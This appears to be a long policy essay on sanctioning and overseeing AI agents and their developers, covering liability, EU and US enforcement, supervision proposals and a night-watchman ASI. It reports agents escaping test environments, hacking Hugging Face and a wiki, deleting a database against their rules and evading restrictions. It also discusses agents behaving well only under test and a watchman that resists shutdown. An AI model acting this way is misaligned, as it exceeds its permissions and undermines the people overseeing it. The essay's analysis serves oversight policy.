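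Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the CAT's funding arrangement as arbitrary but left the system itself intact. The main reason, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, was that the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. An interim arrangement now divides the cost of each trade evenly between the exchange and the brokers on either side. *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), from the securities industry group SIFMA, supports a further challenge in the same court.

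On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay its own costs of running it from money Congress appropriates. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC found the system difficult to administer because 29 organisations own it jointly. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same information. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication, so the current rules still apply.

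The CAT works because investors reach the exchanges through registered brokers, which have to know who their customers are. Most of what agents do involves no such intermediary. The nearest equivalents are banks and payment companies, which also have to identify their customers. The solvent purchase would therefore be much easier to trace than an anonymous edit to a wiki, even without new infrastructure. The CAT also traces a trade only as far as the customer, so an investigator would generally need the customer's own records to find out whether an agent had chosen the trade.

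### Penalising only people and companies

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, thinks the law should pursue the people behind an agent. At an event on 25 September 2026, he said he would "resist this anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he was chairman. Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* quotes his reasoning that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He favoured using existing law, and suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could also apply to AI developers.

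Ferguson also said that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had carried out their instructions. But the PocketOS agent broke its written rules, and METR found that many agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that they were acting outside their task. The argument for holding companies responsible still applies when agents disobey. PocketOS's agent could delete the database only because people had left a powerful token within its reach and built a platform that did not ask for confirmation.

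Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They add that unpredictability is a weak defence, because liability generally depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions.

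Deciding which company should be held responsible is harder. Brinsa objects that "developer" is too imprecise, because a model maker, an application company and a customer can each control part of what an agent does. Ferguson's own record suggests limits on the model maker's liability. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. In his view, the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. By Ferguson's reasoning, the vendor that told the purchasing agent to complete checkouts without asking would be more likely to be liable than the developer of a general-purpose model.

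Laws that require intent can also be hard to apply to agents. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the US Senate that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main US hacking statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer. An agent is not a person, and a company that did not intend its agent to break in may not meet the intent condition.

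Penalties on companies can still achieve all three effects. Companies own assets, expect to be in business next year and can calculate the cost of a penalty, so penalties can deter them more reliably than an agent on a single task. They can also shut an agent down or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did in July. Correction is harder because the company that pays may be unable to make the necessary change. A fine on the freight company would encourage it to require approval for chemical purchases, but only someone with access to the model's weights can retrain the model.

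Deterrence also depends on evidence that the company controls. Suppose a company whose agent causes harm has a 60% chance of paying a $100,000 penalty if it kept full logs and a 20% chance if it did not. Its expected penalty is $60,000 with logs and $20,000 without them. To offset this, a rule requiring logs would need an expected penalty of more than $40,000 for missing records. Logs can also clear a company, which gives careful firms a reason to keep them. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to push companies to record who authorised each task and what limits applied.

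### Punishing an AI system

The problem of intent is one reason some legal scholars have considered punishing AI systems themselves. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined this idea in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), focusing on cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person behind it is criminally at fault.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that a coherent case for punishing AI is possible, and that punishment could deter others and express society's condemnation of the harm. The usual objection is that a machine cannot have a guilty mind. They reply that the law already punishes corporations, which have no minds either, by attributing their employees' mental states to them, and that some offences require no guilty mind.

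They nevertheless reject the idea, because punishing AI would require radical changes to the law and could have serious drawbacks. Modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would deal with the same cases. For hacking, a legislature could make it an offence to run an agent recklessly in a way that leads to a break-in. A court could then convict the company without deciding what the agent intended.

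The three effects of a penalty also support their conclusion. A fine cannot deter an agent that owns nothing. Deleting an agent could deter its owner, but an owner with a backup would lose little. A penalty could change the agent's own behaviour only if the agent had some memory of it, as the sellers in Yu's simulated market did, or was trained on it. A developer can already remove or retrain an agent without a criminal conviction.

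This could change if agents acquired property. Chan and colleagues note that some scholars support legal rights for sufficiently capable future agents. If an agent could own money, a court could take it, and a fine could deter the agent if it valued what the money could buy. But the agent might also have a reason to hide its assets.

### Legal duties without legal rights

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes giving AI agents legal duties but no rights, without making them legal persons. It argues that capable agents can read laws, reason about them and try to comply, so the law should require them to do so. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to.

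The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when that serves the user's interests. A henchman would obey many laws, just as a drug smuggler drives within the speed limit to avoid attention. But it would break the law whenever it expected its user to gain more than they would lose.

Suppose that, in the solvent purchase, the wholesaler checks one licence in 100, a false declaration leads to a $10,000 fine, and the solvent saves the freight company $300 compared with a safer product. The expected fine is $100, which is less than the saving, so a henchman would tick the box. A law-following agent would stop and ask for the licence, whatever the chance of a check. Okamoto, Erol and Erol's purchasing experiment suggests this difference matters in practice, because specifying a penalty could lead a model to treat a legal duty as a cost.

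*Law-Following AI* says that holding users and developers liable is often useful but not enough in some settings. Its main example is government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from penalties. If an agency used AI agents to carry out unlawful orders, there might be nobody to fine. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders, and the article argues that AI agents should too.

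The proposal concentrates on basic criminal, constitutional and tort law, and leaves open exactly which laws agents should follow. It allows an agent to take some legal risks, because a rule that banned any act of doubtful legality would make agents useless for much ordinary business.

The duties would apply to agents, but the sanctions would mostly fall on people. The article suggests fines and liability for those who develop, possess or use henchmen. For high-stakes uses, the person deploying an agent would have to show beforehand that it followed the law. The sanctions would thus deter people and companies, as Ferguson prefers, while the agent itself would be designed to comply. Refusing permission to deploy a henchman, or denying it access to large computing facilities, would keep it from doing harm. Retraining could correct an agent that had broken the law.

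The demonstration is the weak point, because a henchman has good reason to obey the law during a test if an offence would mean its user is refused permission to deploy it. Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, so good conduct there is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. A law-following agent will also make mistakes about the law. It may treat an ordinary cleaning product as a restricted chemical, for example, and refuse a lawful task, to its user's disadvantage.

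### Narrowing an agent's authority

Blycha and colleagues propose controlling what an agent has authority to do instead of relying on its respect for the law. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, would register each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. A machine-readable legal document would set out the agent's authority, and software would check the agent's acts against the document as they happen. The document could also include the legislation and court decisions in force on the day of the act.

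Under such a system, the purchasing agent's document might allow it to buy restricted chemicals only with a recorded licence. The order for solvent would fail, and the attempt would be traceable to the freight company. The design also includes a way to revoke all of an agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch".

A system that evaluates individual acts could also support a milder response. After one false declaration, the agent might lose its authority to buy chemicals but continue to order paper and cleaning cloths. It could regain that authority after a person had checked a month of its purchases. This would resemble the graduated sanctions in the villages Ostrom studied.

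Narrowing an agent's authority mainly incapacitates it. This works even on agents that penalties do not deter, and it may also deter the company, which loses part of the agent's usefulness. It does not correct the model. Like the agents under Abdullah X's guard, the model may keep attempting the forbidden act, and it could succeed wherever the software does not apply. If the restriction covers only one agent's account, the company could start a new agent with full authority, so the restriction would also have to cover the company's other agents for the same task.

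Blycha and colleagues argue that economies with autonomous agents will need infrastructure like theirs to keep functioning, and that broad instability is likely if governments fall too far behind. They list empirical validation among the open questions, so this prediction is untested. The Air Canada case also shows that courts can hold a company responsible without a registry, at least when the victim knows which company they were dealing with.

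The paper also acknowledges that participants outside the framework limit it. It argues that organisations should admit only registered agents, but a wholesaler that does so will lose sales to any competitor that does not. If four out of five wholesalers checked the register, an agent that had lost its authority to buy solvent could still buy it from the fifth, which would also attract every other agent in the same position.

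## Public authorities that investigate and fine

A public authority can require every wholesaler to check a register of agents, which is of little use if one wholesaler in five ignores it. An authority can also demand records that a company would prefer to keep private. This matters because developers held most of the evidence about the agent incidents of 2026. By December, authorities in Europe and the United States had demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was preparing to go further but had not fined either company.

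### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models only from 2 August 2026. Companies can build these models into many products, including agents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

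Before August, the Commission depended on the companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings.

The AI Office normally begins with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also ban particular functions or whole models from the European market, although ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* reports that Brussels is not currently considering this.

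For a developer of general-purpose models with annual worldwide turnover T, the ceiling is

maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion therefore faces a fine of at most €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. ZDFheute estimates OpenAI's maximum fine at just under €400 million, based on 2025 figures.

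Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so if a company's sales have tripled since then, the ceiling is about 1% of its current sales. If the €20 billion developer expects one breach in ten to end in the maximum fine, its expected fine per breach is €60 million, and a breach that saves it more than that is still profitable.

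Losing access to the European market could cost the developer much more than a fine. If a quarter of its sales came from Europe, a complete ban would cost it about €14 million in sales a day, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after 44 days. The threat of a ban could therefore deter a large developer more than a fine would, but only if the developer believes the Commission would impose the ban.

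### The first requests for information

According to Mondaq, the first binding requests date from 29 August. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 6 November it sent them more specific questions about the incidents, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been,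 which models had caused them and which had occurred in Europe.

The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. That was 126 days after OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

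Virkkunen also acknowledged that although companies report incidents to the AI Office, it lacks an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Binding requests do not solve this problem, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

The AI Office also has few people for the work. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. ZDFheute quotes the AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit, who thinks the responsible unit needs many more people and much more technical expertise. It also reports that an EU official admitted Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement. A developer that hears this may reasonably think a fine is less likely.

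### Models that escape during a test

The Commission's case against the two companies faces a legal obstacle, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers go. The exemption could matter a great deal in the Hugging Face case, because most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model.

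A European Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to assess and reduce risks that arise from development.

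The second argument would give the Commission more power to prevent harm. Under the first, a developer with poor containment breaks no rule until one of its agents affects Europe. The German wiki incident might meet that condition, but the Australian Medicare portal incident probably would not, even if the same weakness in containment had caused both. Under the second, the weakness itself could be a violation wherever the agent went.

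The companies may also object to the timing, because the incidents began between April and July, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August. The duties had applied since August 2025, but that does not settle whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct before it had the power to do so.

### Incidents that companies must report

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and this duty applies now. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Thousands of unwanted edits to a wiki may not qualify, although they were an early sign that OpenAI's agents were evading restrictions.

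Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in policing or recruitment, will have a separate duty to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. This in effect postponed the duty to report as well. If an AI recruitment agent unlawfully rejects applicants in 2026, the company that sells it does not yet have to report this under the high-risk rules.

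*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), proposed a broader system in which developers would also report near misses, meaning incidents that could have caused harm but did not. Under that standard, OpenAI might have had to tell the government about the agents' message board in June, after its staff had identified it but before anyone outside the company had suffered a break-in. Broader reporting would produce more unimportant reports, so the authority would need enough staff to find the important ones.

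### Subpoenas in the United States

The US federal government has no agency like the AI Office that enforces a dedicated AI law. Federal investigators rely on general powers, especially the subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony.

The FTC, whose chairman wants to hold people responsible for their AI agents, began an inquiry in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each runs to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, and the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. It wants marketing materials, privacy policies, and records on safety incidents and safeguards.

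The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and a developer whose marketing materials exaggerated the safety of its agents might have deceived its customers. Hugging Face and the wiki's moderator suffered harm without relying on any such claim, so consumer law applies less clearly to their cases. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices, but it can obtain an order that restricts the company's conduct and seek penalties if the company later violates the order.

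California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents that covers testing and development as well as released products. The subpoena requires OpenAI to provide information but does not mean that investigators have found a violation, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes. California's law on the most advanced models, as passed in 2025, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far below the maximum European fine for a large developer.

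Florida's attorney general is seeking a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, Tom's Hardware reports. If granted, the injunction would restrict OpenAI before anyone had decided whether it owed a penalty. Eight other states sued OpenAI on 13 October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, but their case concerns young people's use of ChatGPT.

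Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Audits can create evidence before anything goes wrong, whereas a subpoena can obtain only the records that a company has kept. For example, an auditor could check whether a developer's test environments keep complete logs. Without those logs, investigators with a subpoena might be unable to tell which agent had acted.

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". A company that breaks the accord may damage its reputation, but it faces no penalty under it.

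| Authority or agreement | What it can compel | Possible sanction | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, answers, access to models and corrective steps | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the EU market | Received replies on 24 November |
| FTC | Documents and testimony | Lawsuit and an order restricting conduct; usually no fine for a first violation | Sent demands on 14 October |
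| California's attorney general | Documents and answers | Lawsuit and civil penalties under state law | Served a subpoena in late September |
| White House accord | Nothing | None | Signed on 29 September |

### An order that shut out every user

The US government can also act quickly and bluntly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a way to bypass their safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

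Suppose 40% of the users were foreign nationals. The shutdown blocked all of them, but also the other 60%, whom the order had not targeted. Judged as a monitor, it had a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 100%. Its precision was 40%, the share of foreign nationals among the users, which is the same as if Anthropic had blocked people at random.

An authority can target a restriction only at people or agents that the company can distinguish from others. Better identity checks would have let Anthropic obey the order without shutting out Americans, but Anthropic would have had to collect sensitive data about everyone. If the safeguards had a flaw, Americans could presumably exploit it too, so the government might have avoided the problem by ordering Anthropic to fix the flaw or switch off the affected functions.

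The suspension took effect without the months of questions that preceded any decision in Europe. Such speed helps if a model is dangerous, but it leaves little time to find out whether it is. Biometric Update notes that the suspension raised questions about the government's evidence and how anyone could have it reviewed. A three-week appeal would have come too late for the users who lost access.

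One authority's restriction can also obstruct another's work. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tests important models itself, but according to ZDFheute, the agency waited months for access because the United States had briefly stopped exports. This export stop appears to result from the same order.

### An investigation board and a permanent supervisor

Two proposals would give public authorities more expertise. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. Their proposal, summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, would let the investigator compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. Companies would have to preserve the relevant records,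 as aircraft operators must preserve wreckage.

Arnold and Llerena write that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. OpenAI also restricted the dates that METR could study. A board with subpoena power could have demanded records from outside that period.

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. A board that copied this arrangement would leave penalties to regulators and courts. Engineers might speak more openly to it than to an authority that could fine their employer, although they would still have to worry about what other investigators could obtain.

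The other proposal is continuous supervision, which would begin before any accident. Bank regulators already work this way. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Nuclear regulators go further and station inspectors at power plants. Such inspectors can ask for almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They read frequent routine reports and occasionally investigate one subject in depth.

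At an AI developer, the inspectors could read agents' logs and written reasoning, check the company's safety tests and ask why managers had accepted a particular risk. Peter Wills, who has argued for this form of regulation, would let supervisors prohibit, delay, modify or undo the deployment of a model. Some of the greatest risks may arise before release, so supervisors would also need authority over models that the company uses only internally.

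| | Investigation board | Continuous supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident that meets a stated test | None; the work never stops |
| Access | Compulsory, but limited to the incident | Almost any record, meeting or member of staff |
| Expertise | Investigators who compare incidents across companies, plus outside specialists | A team that knows one company in detail |
| Power to penalise | None on the NTSB model | Orders to delay, change or withdraw a model, possibly with fines |

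OpenAI's decision to continue its test after the correct warning of 27 June shows how a supervisor and a board would differ. A supervisor with access to the company's alerts could have asked for a pause two weeks before the break-in, but it might have accepted the staff's explanation, since the test required agents to hack. A board would have started work only after the break-in, but it could have established why the warning didn't stop the test and shared its findings with every other developer.

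A board also depends heavily on how its trigger is defined. Arnold and Llerena want clear triggers, so that investigators cannot demand records whenever they like. If the trigger were a security incident as the developer defined it, the board would have missed the German wiki case, which OpenAI classified as misaligned behaviour. A test based on whether an agent had acted without permission on somebody else's system would be harder to avoid.

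A supervisor that studies one company at a time can also miss risks that arise between companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said bank supervisors had made this mistake. AI agents from different companies already affect each other, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. AI supervisors could examine several developers on the same question at once, as bank supervisors began to do after the crisis.

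### Capture, secrecy, cost and delay

Supervisors who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook or hope to work there later. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it is a serious problem when supervisors have wide discretion, because outsiders can't easily tell leniency from good judgement. Bank regulators limit it by reassigning supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait before they take a job at a company they have supervised, and having other officials review their work. However, each supervisor who is reassigned takes away some of the detailed knowledge that justified a dedicated team.

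Unlike METR, a board with its own legal powers would not need an invitation to investigate, so it would depend less on good relations with developers. But its experts would probably come from the same small profession as the people they investigated, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest too.

Secrecy makes capture harder to detect, but companies speak more freely to a supervisor that promises confidentiality, and some of what they disclose could help an attacker. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting certain confidential information by law, but they also expect investigators to tell the public what happened. A supervisor could likewise publish the number of alerts it has reviewed and the changes it has ordered without revealing how to break into a model. Inspectors could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices to avoid creating another copy that could be stolen.

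Supervision would cost little compared with the developers' revenue. If a team of 20 cost €250,000 a person each year, supervising the developer with €20 billion in revenue would cost €5 million a year, or 0.025% of that revenue. The government could charge the company a fee to cover this, as bank regulators often do.

Finding the people would be harder, because a team of 15 to 20 for each of six developers would require 90 to 120 experts, two to three times the number who worked on safety at the AI Office. Governments would have to recruit them from a field where the developers pay very well. In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the lawyer Fiona Phillips describes an "imbalance of power" because public institutions lack the developers' technical expertise and knowledge of their models. A single board for the whole industry would need fewer specialists, since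 it would work only on serious incidents.

Several authorities might also ask a company for the same records, as the FTC and California may be doing with OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena would limit investigations to one agency and give it priority over others. Kolt and colleagues suggest instead that different kinds of information could go to different bodies, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies. Overlapping authorities take up more of companies' time, but a developer would have to influence all of them to escape scrutiny.

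Opponents of regulation worry most about delay. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development. A supervisor with the power to hold up every release would slow some useful ones, but weak oversight also causes delays. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents' break-ins, and the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped all use for 18 days. A supervisor that already understood the models might have found a narrower remedy.

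Governments could also confine the strictest duties to the most dangerous cases. Biometric Update describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University for confidential notification, risk assessment and restricted access. These duties would apply only when a model had serious cyber capabilities and its release would foreseeably expose others to harm. This would spare many smaller developers, but someone would have to measure those capabilities reliably before release.

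A country that imposes such duties alone may still fear losing business to developers elsewhere. In September, 22 leaders called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States and China, where most developers of the most advanced models are based, did not sign.

A government could create both a supervisor and a board, as the United States has done in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules, while the separate NTSB investigates crashes and can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. If an AI supervisor had seen the warning of 27 June and let the test continue, a separate board could have investigated that decision too.

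## Proposals for a superintelligent enforcer with minimal powers

Human supervisors can be slow, understaffed or too close to the companies they oversee. Some AI researchers have considered giving a few enforcement tasks to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than any human. Such an enforcer could easily become a tyrant, so these proposals limit it to enforcing a short list of prohibitions, an idea from political philosophy.

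In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defended the "night-watchman state", which protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. It needs a monopoly on force, because a rival militia could undo its protection. Nozick argued that a state that does more, for example by taxing some people to help others, violates their rights. Under a night-watchman state, people could form communities with very different rules, as long as nobody had to join.

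### A treaty between rival powers

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, describes a scenario in which the United States and China are racing to build the first ASI. Researchers have learned how to make AI systems pursue the goals they are meant to pursue, but the country that is behind might start a war to stop its rival from gaining an unbeatable lead. The two countries instead agree on a single ASI to keep the peace.

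This watchman would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary murders to national police. It would prevent anyone from building an ASI of similar power, unless it could verify that the new system would not threaten the peace. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims outside an agreed procedure. To avoid permanently limiting everyone else's AI, it would keep improving itself and allow stronger systems as its own abilities grew.

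If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. This blocks the act instead of penalising it, but it can also deter. Let q be the probability that the watchman stops the act, g the gain if the act succeeds and k the cost of trying. The attempt is not worthwhile when

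(1 − q) × g < k.

An invasion worth $100 billion that costs $5 billion to prepare stops being worthwhile once q exceeds 95%, even if nobody punishes the invader.

Some of the watchman's other duties go beyond those of Nozick's night-watchman state. It would prevent extortion in negotiations between countries and stop any country from claiming large parts of space too early. The essay compares such claims to a hypothetical treaty in 1700 that gave England the whole galaxy beyond Earth in exchange for its parts of Canada. Nobody today would feel bound by that treaty, because its signatories could not have understood what they were giving away. One reader replied that the extra duties could stop countries from agreeing to create the watchman, since most negotiation uses some kind of leverage and few governments would give that up.

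The watchman would leave most large decisions to people. Countries could form a world government and write its constitution, provided that nobody forced them to. The major powers could amend the watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. Requiring consensus protects each power from the others, but it makes change difficult. If five powers each had an independent 80% chance of supporting an amendment, all five would agree only about a third of the time.

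### Why distance defeats punishment

The second proposal concerns a civilisation that has spread to other stars. It grew out of AI 2040, a plan from the non-profit AI Futures Project, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement to the plan mentions that every probe sent to settle another star system could carry a night-watchman ASI. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops that suggestion. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

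Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. If one settlement there conquered another, the news would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, and a response would take at least as long to arrive. Neighbours closer to the aggressor might prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave others to punish it. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. Even the nearest star is more than four light-years away, so a message would take about 17 times that long to reach it.

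Delay also weakens agreements. Forethought imagines an agreement between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in Andromeda. Earl devotes resources to something Andy values, and Andy promises to run digital copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl might keep devoting resources for two million years before he finds out, and stopping then would not recover what he had already used.

Forethought is most worried about three kinds of harm. Settlers might waste enormous resources racing each other to claim territory. A settlement might create suffering on an astronomical scale, and if defence is easier than attack, outsiders could not intervene. Someone might also trigger a catastrophe that spreads across space. The main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of the universe that would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. It would arrive without warning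 and leave no survivors in its path to punish whoever caused it.

### What the watchman on a probe would do

Because punishment would come too late, Forethought proposes preventing these acts locally. Each watchman would keep a "decisive strategic advantage" over its settlement, meaning nobody there could defeat it. To keep that advantage, it would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new ASIs, and ensure that every new ASI either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. It would also need to audit how people used computing power, and probably to watch every large industrial facility.

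The watchman would stop settlers from building weapons that could threaten other systems and from doing anything else prohibited. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the watchman and obeyed the rules against racing, so any new settlement would have a watchman too. Slow probes without self-replicating technology could safely travel without one. More capable probes would need one on board from the start, because settlers with a head start might outrun or overpower a watchman sent later.

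The watchman could also enforce contracts such as Earl and Andy's, if both asked it to. Forethought tentatively also suggests taxes to pay for shared projects, such as research or defence against aliens. Nozick would not have accepted taxes for research.

The case for this design can be set out as six premises and a conclusion:

1. A single settlement could cause enormous harm, either across space or within its own borders.
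2. Among a very large number of settlements, at least one eventually would, unless something stopped it.
3. Distant authorities would learn of the act too late to stop or usefully punish it.
4. Prevention therefore requires an enforcer inside each settlement that is stronger than anyone there.
5. Engineers could build an enforcer that follows a short, well-specified code, almost never fails and never exceeds its powers.
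6. Living under this enforcer would cost less than the harms it prevented.

Every probe able to found a dangerous settlement should therefore carry one.

The second premise relies on there being many settlements. If each of 10 billion settlements independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 99.995%. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025) uses this reasoning to argue that some galaxy-wide disaster would be effectively certain if such disasters are possible.

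Disasters that spread through space may not be possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that even the most advanced technology could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. One comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that disasters on that scale would be possible only if known physics is seriously mistaken. Another points out that settlements moving apart fast enough would pass beyond the reach of any single disaster. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, rejects his Hobbesian picture of warring colonies and warns that such fears could needlessly delay settlement. These replies weaken the case based on spreading disasters but do little to address the worry about suffering, which a settlement could cause without any new physics.

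### Trusting the enforcer

The fifth premise contains three doubtful claims, one of which is that the watchman would stay within its powers. Forethought treats this claim as decisive, and says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees. It does not think anyone should trust a current government with such surveillance, because tools for finding terrorists can also find political dissidents. It hopes engineers will eventually build AI systems with provably limited remits, which would examine private information and reveal only what enforcement required.

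One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggested that an AI inspector could have its memory wiped of everything except the official report, whereas a human who searches a laboratory for biological weapons cannot forget the laboratory's trade secrets. Another reader answered that people have little reason to believe that searches serve only their stated purpose, and that governments would be tempted to extend them. The laboratory, and not only the inspector's owner, would therefore have to be able to verify the wiping.

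The treaty essay largely assumes that the watchman will have the intended aims. One reader doubted this because narrow training can change a model's behaviour much more widely, as it did with Ye and Steinhardt's finetuned agents. A system trained to keep the peace might also acquire other values, and a rival power could not assume it was neutral.

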